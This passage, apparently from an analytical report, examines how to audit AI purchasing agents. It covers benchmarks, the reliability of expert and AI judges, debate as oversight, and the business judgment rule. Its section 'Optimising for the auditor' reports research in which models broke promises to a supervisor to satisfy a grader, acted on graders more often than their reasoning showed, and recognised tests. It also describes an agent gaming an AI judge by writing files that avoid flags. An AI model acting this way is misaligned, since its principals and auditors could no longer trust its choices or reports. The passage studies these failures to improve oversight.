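| Li and Shi, PrincipalBench | Protecting secrets and positions without refusing legitimate requests | No harm |
| Huang and colleagues, LoyalAgent-Bench | Making progress without leaks, and choosing what sound evidence supports | No leak, but a wrong choice if the agent had seen the $810 offer |
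| Liu, SovereignPA-Bench | Booking the cheapest suitable option with the required approvals and a truthful report | Failure |
| Anthropic, Project Vend | Making a profit | $2,600 of avoidable cost |

The purchase would pass two of the tests, which are closer to compliance audits because they check whether the agent stayed within its authority and kept its principal's confidences. The others check in different ways whether the principal could have done better.

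Even tests that measure the same thing can rank agents differently, depending on how they average the results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated online business, reports that the agents that won the most value per deal sometimes held out until the talks collapsed. Suppose one agent completes all ten negotiations and wins 60% of the available value in each, while another wins 80% in seven and loses the other three deals. The second agent does better per completed deal but averages only 56% across all ten negotiations. The first agent is the better choice for a firm that needs all ten products, while the second might suit a firm that can easily buy elsewhere.

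### What an auditor could reuse

The tests by Microsoft, by Liu, Li and Shi, and by Huang and colleagues do not cover the leading models of late 2026. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's near-perfect purchasing score suggests some weaknesses may disappear quickly. Auditors should therefore use the reported failures to decide what to look for in a newer agent, not to estimate how often it will fail.

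The failure rates would be a poor guide to real purchases even for the same models. In Liu's negotiation test, the counterparty uses pressure or deception in six of every seven scenarios, and a firm's regular suppliers probably behave better. But the tests also make one part of the job easier than in practice, because the agent is told what its principal wants. Liu acknowledges that every breach in the booking test violates an instruction the agent had received. Such a test can't show whether an agent would realise, without being told, that building inspectors need laptops with long battery life.

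The checks for breaches carry over best to audits. An auditor with a written mandate and the agent's messages can look for missing approvals and revealed limits much as Liu's program does. Checking whether the agent's reports are true takes more work, because the auditor also needs records from the supplier or platform.

Outcome optimality is harder to use, because a real auditor rarely knows the seller's floor. The auditor could substitute the lowest offer they can find. Using an $810 offer in place of the assumed $780 floor raises the $940 laptop's score from 0.27 to 0.32. The score is too high whenever the seller would have accepted less than that offer.

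The buyer's limit is uncertain too, because the firm's $1,000 cap may not be the most it would have paid. If the firm would have refused to pay more than $950, the $940 purchase scores only 0.06, with the seller's floor still at $780. An auditor can avoid relying on either the floor or the limit by reporting that the agent paid $130 more per machine than it needed to, though this still requires evidence that the cheaper offer was genuine and suitable.

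Meetings have no market price, so an auditor has to ask the principal for their preferences. The auditor could pick 50 meeting requests at random and show the principal the slots that were free at the time, without revealing which one the agent booked. The principal would rate each slot from 0 to 1, and the auditor could then calculate the score Microsoft used. Repeating ten of the requests a week later would show how consistent the ratings are. If the principal rates the same slot 0.8 one week and 0.4 the next, the auditor shouldn't criticise the agent for booking a slot rated 0.1 below the best one.

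## Who is competent to judge, and can another AI do it?

A principal can rate free meeting slots, but most of an agent's decisions need a judge with knowledge the principal may not have, such as an experienced buyer. The judge could also be another AI model. Either way, the auditor has to find out how often the judge is wrong, because even trained experts disagree about the same decision more than most people expect.

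### Four kinds of knowledge

An auditor of the laptop firm's purchases would need to know about auditing, buying, AI agents and the firm itself. The table pairs each kind of knowledge with a mistake it helps to prevent.

| Knowledge | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Audit method | Drawing the sample from the agent's own log, which may omit some orders |
| The domain of the decision | Accepting $940 as a normal price for the laptop |
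| How agents work | Taking the agent's stated reason as the cause of its choice, and so recommending the wrong remedy |
| The principal | Overlooking that building inspectors need long battery life |

Few people have all the knowledge such an audit needs, so INTOSAI requires in ISSAI 3000 that the audit team have the necessary competence collectively. It expects the team to know auditing, research design and social science methods, and accepts that some audits also need experts in computing or law. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Guide to the Audit of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration* (2026) gives equal weight to technical, organisational, legal and ethical aspects.

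A team can hire the expertise it lacks. Under ISSAI 3000, outside experts must be free of relationships that could impair their objectivity. The auditor may use their work as evidence but remains fully responsible for the conclusions. ISA 620, the IAASB's standard on using experts in audits of financial statements, takes the same position. It requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to set the task, and then assess the expert's assumptions, methods and source data.

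Suppose a machine-learning specialist runs the laptop agent 60 times and reports that it usually takes the first quote. The auditor doesn't need to be able to repeat the test, but should ask whether the specialist used the same model and instructions as the firm, and whether the firm's real orders show the same pattern.

### Who pays the auditor

The people who know most about an agent usually work for its provider, so they have an interest in a favourable verdict. An outside auditor has a similar interest if the provider pays for the audit and decides whether to rehire the auditor.

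INTOSAI requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Even an honest auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable, informed person would doubt their objectivity. INTOSAI sees a particular risk in performance audits because the auditor helps choose the criteria and also applies them. An auditor who wants the provider's business next year could set the limit for overpaying at 20% instead of 5%, and nobody could point to a false statement in the report.

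An experiment with factories suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

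The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone made the difference. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a purchase. Still, providers could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to agents, and a second team could rejudge a random tenth of the files. If a firm's board hires the auditor instead, the provider has less influence, although it may still control access to the model.

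### How far do experts agree?

Two people who each approve 90% of purchases at random will agree on 82% of them. Studies of reviewers therefore often report kappa, the measure described earlier, which corrects for chance agreement. If the two people agree on 91% of purchases, halfway between 82% and 100%, kappa is 0.5.

Doctors have long judged one another's decisions from medical records, and they don't agree very well. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, report that Goldman's 1992 review of studies measuring this agreement found an average kappa of 0.31. A later review by Lilford and colleagues found values from 0.32 to 0.70.

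Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked 14 trained physicians to review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated about 23% of the deaths of patients in active treatment as at least possibly preventable, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers. After allowing for this disagreement and for how ill the patients were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that better care would have given only 0.5% of these patients three more months in good mental health. Many of the apparent errors were the opinion of one unusually critical reviewer.

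The largest differences appear when many people judge the same cases. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read 319 reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital and decide whether medical care had caused each problem. One physician blamed the care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs was 0.26, and the 30 physicians never unanimously blamed the care. Neither their experience nor their attitudes to patient safety explained the differences.

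Insurance underwriters vary just as much. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which about 50 underwriters priced realistic policies that protect financial firms against fraud. The researchers divided the difference between two underwriters' prices by the average of the two. For example, prices of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by about 55%.

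*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%. If experienced buyers differed half as much as underwriters about a fair price for a laptop, two buyers' estimates would typically be further apart than $810 and $940. An auditor should therefore compare actual offers wherever possible instead of asking one expert what the laptop was worth.

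Experts also contradict themselves. Sibony noted in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that people may answer differently when they meet the same problem twice without recognising it. His most striking examples of inconsistent judgement were reviews of employees' performance, which resemble an audit of an agent's decisions. The auditor could include ten files twice, without telling the reviewers, to see how often each one changes their mind.

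### What improves agreement

Letting reviewers discuss a case may only appear to make their verdicts more reliable. In one hospital study, pairs of physicians rated whether treatment had caused an abnormal laboratory result, discussed it and rated it again. The reliability of the ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 across different pairs. Each pair had mostly settled on its own view, which another pair might not share. Auditors should record individual verdicts before any discussion.

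Detailed instructions don't guarantee that reviewers will agree either. Strahl and colleagues developed a manual for judging German doctors' reports on whether people were fit to work. They trained 19 experienced physicians for two days and had them review the same 20 reports. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the physicians' agreement was 0.89 on whether a report used the standard form, but only 0.09 on how well it assessed the effects of a person's limitations on their working life. On the most important question, whether the report's reasoning held together, it was 0.39. Auditors using a checklist could likewise agree closely on whether the paperwork for a laptop order was complete, but hardly at all on whether the laptop was a good choice.

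Reviewers seem to agree more where people already know what good work looks like. In *Profiling quality of care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), physicians rated the care of several conditions. Differences between patients' records accounted for 46% of the variation in ratings for diabetes and for high blood pressure, but only 16% for acute conditions. The rest came from the reviewers and from noise. Reviewers will probably agree more about an agent's decisions on printer paper than about its decisions on a consultant's report.

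Reviewers' professions matter too. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of an American study, reports that nurses and physicians who judged the same records agreed about the quality of care only a little more than chance would predict. If a buyer and an engineer disagree about a laptop, the auditor should check whether they are judging different things before averaging their scores.

### When most of the flags are wrong

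Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 4% of them are bad. Reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones but also flag 5% of the sound ones. They flag 320 of the 400 bad decisions and 480 of the 9,600 sound ones. That is 800 flags, or 8% of all decisions, and 60% of the flags are wrong.

These are good reviewers by the standards of the medical studies. But there are 24 sound decisions for every bad one, so even a low error rate on sound decisions produces many false flags. In a sample of 300, the reviewers would flag about 24 orders on average, although only 12 were bad. An auditor who reported every flag as a bad purchase would report about twice the true rate.

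If the auditor knows the reviewers' error rates, it is possible to correct the estimate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the correction gives (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), so an estimated 4% of the decisions were bad. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate is really 7%, the same 8% flagged implies that only 1.4% of the decisions were bad. Even testing the reviewers on 300 orders known to be sound would measure a 5% rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points either way.

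A second reviewer with the same error rates can help in different ways, depending on how the auditor combines the verdicts.

| Rule for calling a decision bad | Bad decisions caught, of 400 | Sound decisions wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 320 | 480 | 60% |
| Both of two reviewers flag it | 256 | 24 | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 384 | 936 | 71% |
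| At least two of three flag it | 358 | 70 | 16% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree suits a report that accuses the agent of specific mistakes. If the aim is to find possible frauds, the auditor might prefer to follow up anything either reviewer flags.

The table's figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the first reviewer's false flags arose because the file didn't mention that the cheaper supplier was out of stock. A second reviewer who reads the same file will repeat all 240 of those mistakes. Even if a decision is flagged only when both reviewers agree, about half of the remaining flags will be wrong. In such cases, calling the supplier helps more than adding another expert.

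A low kappa doesn't always mean that reviewers are bad. *External Validation of a Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)* points out that kappa tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the reviewers work just as well. Two of the reviewers above would have a kappa of about 0.29 when 4% of decisions are bad, and about 0.58 when half are. Rarity may partly explain low kappas among doctors who review preventable deaths, but not among Forster's physicians, because medical care had probably caused nearly half of their cases.

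The number of reviewers an auditor needs therefore depends on how common bad decisions are. Forster and colleagues estimated that their average reviewer caught 64% of the cases that medical care had caused and wrongly blamed care in 17% of the others. If three such reviewers all blamed the care, they were more than 95% likely to be right. With the laptop agent, where only 4% of decisions are bad, three unanimous reviewers of this quality would be right about 69% of the time, and it would take five to pass 95%.

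Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of preventable deaths and calculated that, with agreement between reviewers at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before imposing sanctions or changing its procedures. No firm will pay that many buyers to examine one laptop order. It is much more practical to use expert reviews to estimate the overall rate of poor decisions and find patterns, and to criticise an individual purchase only on firmer evidence, such as a dated offer at a lower price.

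### Setting up an AI judge

An AI judge could review many more decisions at low cost. The auditor gives a model the firm's instructions, the criteria and the reconstructed file, then asks for a verdict that quotes the supporting evidence. The model can check each criterion separately, or compare the agent's choice with another option, with neither labelled. The auditor can also leave the result of the purchase out of the file so that it doesn't bias the verdict, but if the model was trained after the purchase, its training data may include news of the supplier's bankruptcy.

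AI judges seem to do best when experts have broken the question into specific criteria. In *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had physicians write such criteria. GPT-4.1 then agreed with physicians on whether answers met them about as often as the physicians agreed with one another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked the broader question of which of two answers was better overall. Experts agreed with the AI judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

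Both results concern models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may well do better. But an auditor can't assume they will judge a particular firm's orders better, because error rates depend on the task. If 4% of decisions were bad and a judge caught all of them, but it raised false alarms as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when reviewing its own reasoning, about 94% of its flags would be wrong.

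AI judges also have biases that human reviewers may not share: they can favour whichever option comes first, longer answers, or text by the same model. An auditor can test for the first by swapping the order of the options and for the second by adding a few empty sentences to the agent's explanation. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to something irrelevant. Testing for the third requires a judge from another developer. That is a sensible precaution anyway, because running the same judge twice doesn't provide a second independent opinion, and a model that overlooks battery life when it buys a laptop will probably overlook it again when it judges the purchase.

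### Judging every decision

An AI judge can read all 10,000 orders instead of a sample of 300, which helps it find rare disasters. The sample would probably miss all five payments to a fraudster, while a judge that catches 80% of such cases would find four on average. The judge could also flag a fraud on the day it happens, when the bank may still be able to recover the money.

With the error rates above, the judge would flag 800 orders, and an expert would need 267 hours to check them at 20 minutes each. If the firm skips this check, it will discipline suppliers and change instructions because of flags that are mostly wrong. Having the judge read every order also removes only the uncertainty from sampling. If the judge always approves five-hour laptops for inspectors, it will be wrong about all of them, and the report will still look precise because it covers the whole year.

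An auditor can combine the two methods. The AI judge assesses every order, and experts independently assess a random sample of 300, including orders the judge approved. If the judge flags 8% of all orders, but in the sample it flags 4 percentage points more than the experts do, the auditor subtracts the difference and gets a corrected estimate of 4%. This estimate draws on every order without assuming that the judge is accurate.

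There is a limit to how many expert reviews an AI judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no way of correcting the judge can reduce the number of expert-checked cases by more than half. If the same limit applied to the laptop firm, an auditor who needed 1,200 expert reviews without the judge would still need at least 600 with it. A judge much better at buying than the agent could save more reviews, but the firm should then consider having the judge do the buying instead.

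### AI agents in audit work

Auditors are already trying out agents of their own. In *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026) of the Swiss Federal Audit Office describe how an agent could run the software that auditors have used since about the 1960s to search accounts and test transactions. The office is moving toward this in early experiments. The agent connects to each tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other software, and each use of a tool can be logged.

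In Willig and Schreyer's illustration, an auditor asks for suspicious accounting entries from one quarter. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, a second tool finds 127 anomalies, and a third selects 23 high-risk cases for the auditor to examine. Agents could also prepare a briefing before the audit and draft the report afterwards. Willig and Schreyer would introduce the tools one at a time, limit each agent's access to what it needs, and leave the judgement to the auditor.

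The Big Four accounting firms estimate that AI agents will do 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029, according to *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026).

Most of this work is finding entries that break a rule or look unusual, which is closer to compliance auditing than to judging a choice. It can also miss problems. An anomaly detector wouldn't flag a $940 order if the agent always overpaid by the same amount. In the Swiss illustration, a person sees 23 entries and not the other 15,397. The auditor is still responsible for those, and could examine a random 100 of them to check that the tools aren't discarding real problems.

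### When the agent knows more than the auditor

An agent's decisions are hardest to audit when it is better at the task than any available judge, because its best choices may look like mistakes. Suppose the agent pays a punctual supplier $940 for a laptop that another supplier sells for $810, because it has concluded from months of delivery data that the cheaper supplier has a 20% chance of being late. The punctual supplier is the better choice when that chance is above 17.3%. The auditor's experts would have guessed 10%, so they would call the purchase a waste of money.

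One response is to break the agent's argument into claims that the auditor can check. Anyone can check whether the delivery data exist and repeat the break-even calculation. The agent's estimate of a 20% risk of late delivery is harder to check, but the auditor can examine 200 other deliveries to which the agent assigned about the same risk. If roughly 40 of them were late, its estimates deserve some trust, even if nobody understands how it makes them. If only five were late, the agent is much too pessimistic about suppliers.

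Checking an agent's claims one by one works less well for long arguments. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the auditor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Checking the claims also doesn't reveal what the agent left out, such as a third supplier that was both cheap and punctual.

Debate is meant to expose such omissions. One model defends the purchase, another attacks it, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. The judge may never have thought of the third supplier, but can easily verify its offer once the attacking model has pointed it out.

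*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a debate between AI models helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read. The models could read the story, while the judges saw only the models' arguments, along with quotations that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

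Quotations could supply the information these judges lacked. Debate seems to help less when judges have the information but can't reason well enough. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped weaker AI judges when only the debaters had read the text. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate is therefore more promising for showing an auditor a missing quote than for explaining an argument that the auditor can't follow.

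The size of the gap in ability matters as well. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in several games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the better of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, the weaker side succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% when it had to find a hidden flaw in code.

A dishonest debater can also build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can win without doing vastly more work than the dishonest one. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimated probabilities of its parts don't change its conclusion. The laptop decision might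 not be stable, because a delivery risk of 17% favours one supplier and 18% the other. But when the options are that close, it matters little which one the agent chose.

### Optimising for the auditor

All of these methods become less reliable if developers train agents to satisfy them. The strongest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training, but they also use the term for tests and monitors of models already in use, so it would include an auditor's AI judge.

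Usually, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart, because graders mostly reward what developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded something other than what the developer wanted. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

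The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

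Training that directly rewards cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

o3 dates from 2025, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that companies give their products. The invented documents may also have made both copies think more about honesty in general. So the figures don't show how often a current purchasing agent would put its auditor ahead of its principal. They do show that ordinary training can produce this tendency without anyone intending it.

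Suppose a provider trains its agent to reduce the share of purchases that an AI judge flags. With the earlier error rates, the judge flags 8% of decisions. If the agent stopped making bad decisions, the judge would still flag 5%, because it wrongly flags one sound decision in 20. If the agent instead learned to write files that never raised a false alarm, the rate would fall to 3.2% without any purchase improving, so the training would reward writing such files more than eliminating bad decisions.

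Reading the agent's reasoning would catch only some of this. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the o3 versions mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%. An auditor could instead tell an agent that "the auditor checks only the price" and watch what it buys, but capable models may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. This is why Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training, which an auditor usually can't do without the provider's help.

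An auditor can still look for cases in which the published criteria conflict with the principal's interest. For instance, one criterion might limit the agent to paying 5% more than the lowest price, when the only laptop with a suitable battery costs 8% more. An agent that knows who will use the laptop and still buys an unsuitable one may be trying to meet the criterion rather than serve the firm. It may also be following a badly written rule, so the auditor should repeat the test after telling the agent that it may exceed the limit for a good reason.

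Keeping some checks out of training helps too. If an agent's score rises from 90% to 98% on the criteria its developer trained it on but stays at 85% on the others, the improvement is probably limited to the trained criteria. However, withholding criteria conflicts with ISSAI 3000, which requires auditors to discuss their criteria with the audited body. One compromise is to disclose every criterion but keep the test orders and the AI judge secret, and to have experts review a fresh random sample of real purchases each time.

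## Where do competent auditors disagree, and who should decide?

Some disagreements between the experts who review an agent's purchases come from slips, and rereading the file resolves them. But two competent auditors can agree on everything the agent did and still reach opposite verdicts. Whether more evidence would help then depends on why they disagree.

### Four disagreements

Competent auditors can disagree about facts and risks. Suppose one auditor thinks the cheaper laptop supplier has a 10% chance of delivering late, and another thinks 25%. The cheaper supplier is the better choice only if the risk is below about 17.3%, so the auditors reach opposite verdicts on the same order.

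If one auditor estimates a supplier's risk of late delivery at 10% and another at 25%, enough evidence can settle the disagreement. If four of the supplier's previous 40 deliveries were late, that record is about 18 times as likely under a 10% risk as under a 25% risk. If ten were late, it is about 40 times as likely under 25%. But a new supplier's record of five punctual deliveries is only 2.5 times as likely under 10%, so either auditor could reasonably keep their estimate. They might also disagree about whether to count deliveries from before the supplier changed couriers.

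Competent auditors can disagree about how to weigh time against money. Suppose an agent books an engineer a direct flight for $420 instead of a $260 one that takes four hours longer, so the firm pays $40 for each hour saved. An auditor who values the engineer's time at $60 an hour would approve, while one who values it at $30 would object. The firm's travel policy or past bookings might show which figure is closer to its own. But if nobody at the firm has ever decided what an engineer's time is worth, the auditors have no fact to discover, and the firm has to choose a figure. It would be unfair to judge the agent's earlier bookings by that figure.

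Competent auditors can disagree about whose interests an agent should consider. Suppose a supplier means to quote $810 a laptop but types $81, and the agent immediately buys 20 for $1,620. One auditor calls this the best purchase of the year, while another thinks no decent buyer would exploit such an obvious mistake. The agent's messages may show whether it noticed the mistake, and the supplier's reaction may show how much goodwill the firm lost, but neither determines how much the agent owed the supplier.

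Principals can also disagree with one another. If the finance department wants cheap laptops and the inspectors want long battery life, the board can decide. A couple who share a holiday-booking agent have no one with authority to settle a disagreement, so an auditor who declares one of them right is taking sides in their dispute.

Competent auditors can disagree about whether an agent should follow a person's wishes or protect his welfare. Suppose a man with diabetes tells his grocery agent to order six large bottles of cola a week, and it does. A doctor can estimate the harm, and someone can find out whether the man understands it by talking to him. If he does, one auditor may still think the agent served him well and another that it failed him. More evidence would not settle this, because they disagree about what such an agent is for.

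Real disputes often mix these disagreements. To separate them, auditors can swap one assumption at a time. If the auditor who estimated a 25% risk of delay recalculates with the other's 10% and changes the verdict, the two were arguing about the risk and should look for more delivery records. If the verdict stays the same, they differ about something else, such as whether the firm could absorb the $31,200 cost of a late order, which the firm can judge better than either auditor.

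### How courts limit second-guessing

Courts face similar disputes when shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money. American courts usually avoid ruling on whether the decision was good. They apply the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware calls the centrepiece of its corporation law. The rule applies even if the decision turns out to have been unwise.

The leading statement of the business judgment rule comes from *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 decision of Delaware's Supreme Court. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless shareholders who sue produce facts that undermine this presumption, courts will leave board decisions in place, "even bad ones", according to H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis*, a note in an open legal casebook. Directors are liable for failing to inform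 themselves only if they were grossly negligent. The presumption doesn't protect directors who profit personally from a decision at the company's expense.

The rule makes it very hard to win a case based on carelessness alone. H2O's *The Duty of Care*, another casebook chapter, describes how a New York court cleared the directors of American Express, who had given up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing reason. The chapter lists only one case in which Delaware's courts made directors who had no conflict of interest pay for a lack of care, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985).

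Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980, without consulting the board, he suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker a price of $55 a share for the whole company. He based the figure on what a buyer could borrow and repay, not on an estimate of the company's value. A week later the directors heard a 20-minute presentation, had no documents to study, and approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a social event for the opening of the Chicago opera, though no director had read it.

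The directors pointed out that $55 was about 45% above the market price of $38. The court replied that a premium alone couldn't show that the price was fair, especially since the directors believed the market undervalued the company. It considered only the information reasonably available on the day of the meeting and excluded what the directors learned over the next four months. It found them grossly negligent because of how they had decided, and it didn't need to establish that $55 was too low to do so.

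Competent people disagreed about this case too. The trial judge had ruled for the directors, and some of the Supreme Court's judges dissented. Trans Union's bankers had spent three months looking for a higher bid and found one serious candidate, which never made an offer. Holders of almost 70% of the shares voted for the sale, although the Supreme Court held that the board hadn't told them everything they needed to know.

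The laptop agent behaved much like Trans Union's board in accepting the first quote. The price was $60 below the firm's limit, but that is as poor a guide to the laptop's value as the 45% premium was to Trans Union's.

The ruling caused an uproar. Directors' liability insurance became far more expensive, and Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Such clauses are now standard, and according to H2O, a Delaware court probably wouldn't hold directors liable on the same facts today.

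Lawyers also disagree about what the business judgment rule does. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* describes two interpretations. Under the first, the rule raises the threshold for liability from ordinary negligence to something worse, such as gross negligence. Under the second, courts don't examine the merits at all unless the challenger first shows that a condition of the rule is unmet. An auditor who borrowed the rule would have to choose between them. The first would have the auditor ask only whether the agent was grossly careless, which is a lenient test. The second would give the board no opinion on the agent's choice unless a condition was unmet.

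### Do the reasons for the rule apply to software?

One reason for the rule is that fear of liability for failed ventures would stop directors from taking useful risks. Truth on the Market's *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (2011) explains that managers are already too cautious for many shareholders. Shareholders can afford some failures because they can spread their money across many companies, but managers usually have only one job and get paid even if the company just breaks even.

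An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, but its provider does. If auditors gave the agent a bad mark for every late delivery, the provider might train it always to choose the punctual supplier. When the cheaper supplier has a 10% risk of delay, choosing the punctual one costs the firm an average of $1,100 more per order. The concern about deterrence therefore still applies, but to the provider. It is weaker for an audit than for a lawsuit, because an unfavourable report doesn't by itself make anyone pay damages.

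The argument about spreading risk works less well for software. A shareholder with stakes in 50 companies can tolerate one board's mistake because the other 49 boards probably won't make the same one. If all 50 companies use the same purchasing agent, one weakness in it could cost them all money in the same week. This is a reason to examine an agent's decisions more closely than a board's.

Another reason for the rule is that judges lack business expertise. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which Truth on the Market quotes, Delaware's Chancellor Allen wrote that courts reviewing boards don't apply the "reasonable person" test normally used for negligence. Judges also can't rerun a board meeting with one fact changed, but an audit team can hire experienced buyers, ask other suppliers for prices, and give the agent the same order again. The auditor's expertise should be enough to judge a laptop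 purchase. Lack of expertise is a stronger reason to defer when the agent knows more than any available expert, as it might about delivery risks.

Finally, shareholders choose the directors and can vote them out. A firm also chooses its agent, and may be able to switch providers more easily than shareholders can replace a board. But that choice protects the firm only if it can tell whether the agent buys well. The provider may also replace the model without asking, as if a company changed its directors without a vote. A principal's freedom to choose its agent is therefore a reason to give the principal more information about the agent's decisions.

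Delaware's charter clauses suggest a compromise in which a firm could tell its auditor in advance how much to defer, for example by asking for no opinion on orders below $500. The firm would set that limit itself and could change it after a bad year.

### Three forms of verdict

An auditor can judge whether the agent made the best choice, whether a competent agent could have made the same choice, or only whether the agent took care and had no conflicts of interest. The table applies these standards to the $940 purchase. It assumes that the $810 machine was equivalent and available, that on-time delivery matters to the firm, and that nobody paid to influence the agent.

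| Verdict | If the cheaper supplier was certain to be on time | If competent buyers put its risk of delay anywhere from 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the best choice? | No, the firm overpaid by $2,600 | No at 10%, yes at 25% |
| Could a competent agent have made it? | No, because the extra 16% bought nothing | Yes, because some competent buyers would pay for punctuality |
| Did the agent take care, and was it free of conflicts? | It took too little care, and the auditor found no conflict | It took too little care, and the auditor found no conflict |

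When the risk of delay is uncertain, auditors could tell the board that the purchase was "possibly the best", "acceptable" or "careless". All three verdicts would be right, because the agent made a defensible choice without doing the work that would have justified it. Auditors should therefore state in their report which question they are answering.

Comparing an agent's decision with the best available choice gives a firm the most useful number, which is how much money it could have saved. This works well for identical goods with prices recorded by date. For more complicated decisions, the auditor has to judge the risks and how much each consideration matters to the principal before naming a best option. An auditor who, for example, values an engineer's time at $30 an hour could easily present that opinion as a measurement.

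Asking what a competent agent could have done allows for reasonable disagreement, and it resembles the duty of care that human agents owe. But it is hard to decide how wide a range of decisions to accept. If experienced buyers disagree as much as the insurance underwriters did, an auditor who accepts any price one of them would pay will hardly ever object.

An agent could also stay inside the range and still serve its principal badly. Suppose the auditor accepts any price up to 5% above the lowest suitable offer, and the agent always pays 4% above it. Every order passes, but a firm that spends $5 million a year overpays by about $192,000. An auditor who uses a range should also report where in the range the agent's choices usually fall.

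An audit opinion limited to whether the agent took care and avoided conflicts of interest lets the firm decide what it values. It may be the only honest option when nobody can judge the choice itself. But an agent could collect six quotes, document them carefully and then pick the most expensive for no good reason, and an auditor who looked only at how thoroughly it searched would approve. For ordinary purchases, it is probably best to check the choice against an acceptable range and give a separate opinion on how the agent made it.

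### The case against auditing decisions

Some people may reasonably want no audit of this kind. A person who tells an agent to "just get me a kettle" has decided that kettles aren't worth much thought. An auditor who complains that the agent spent an extra $8 is being paternalistic, because the user also wanted to avoid making the decision.

One reply is that an audit informs the principal without reversing the purchase. The auditor can also count the user's saved time as a benefit. This reply works well when the principal asked for the audit, but less well when a regulator audits consumers' agents and penalises them for following their users' wishes.

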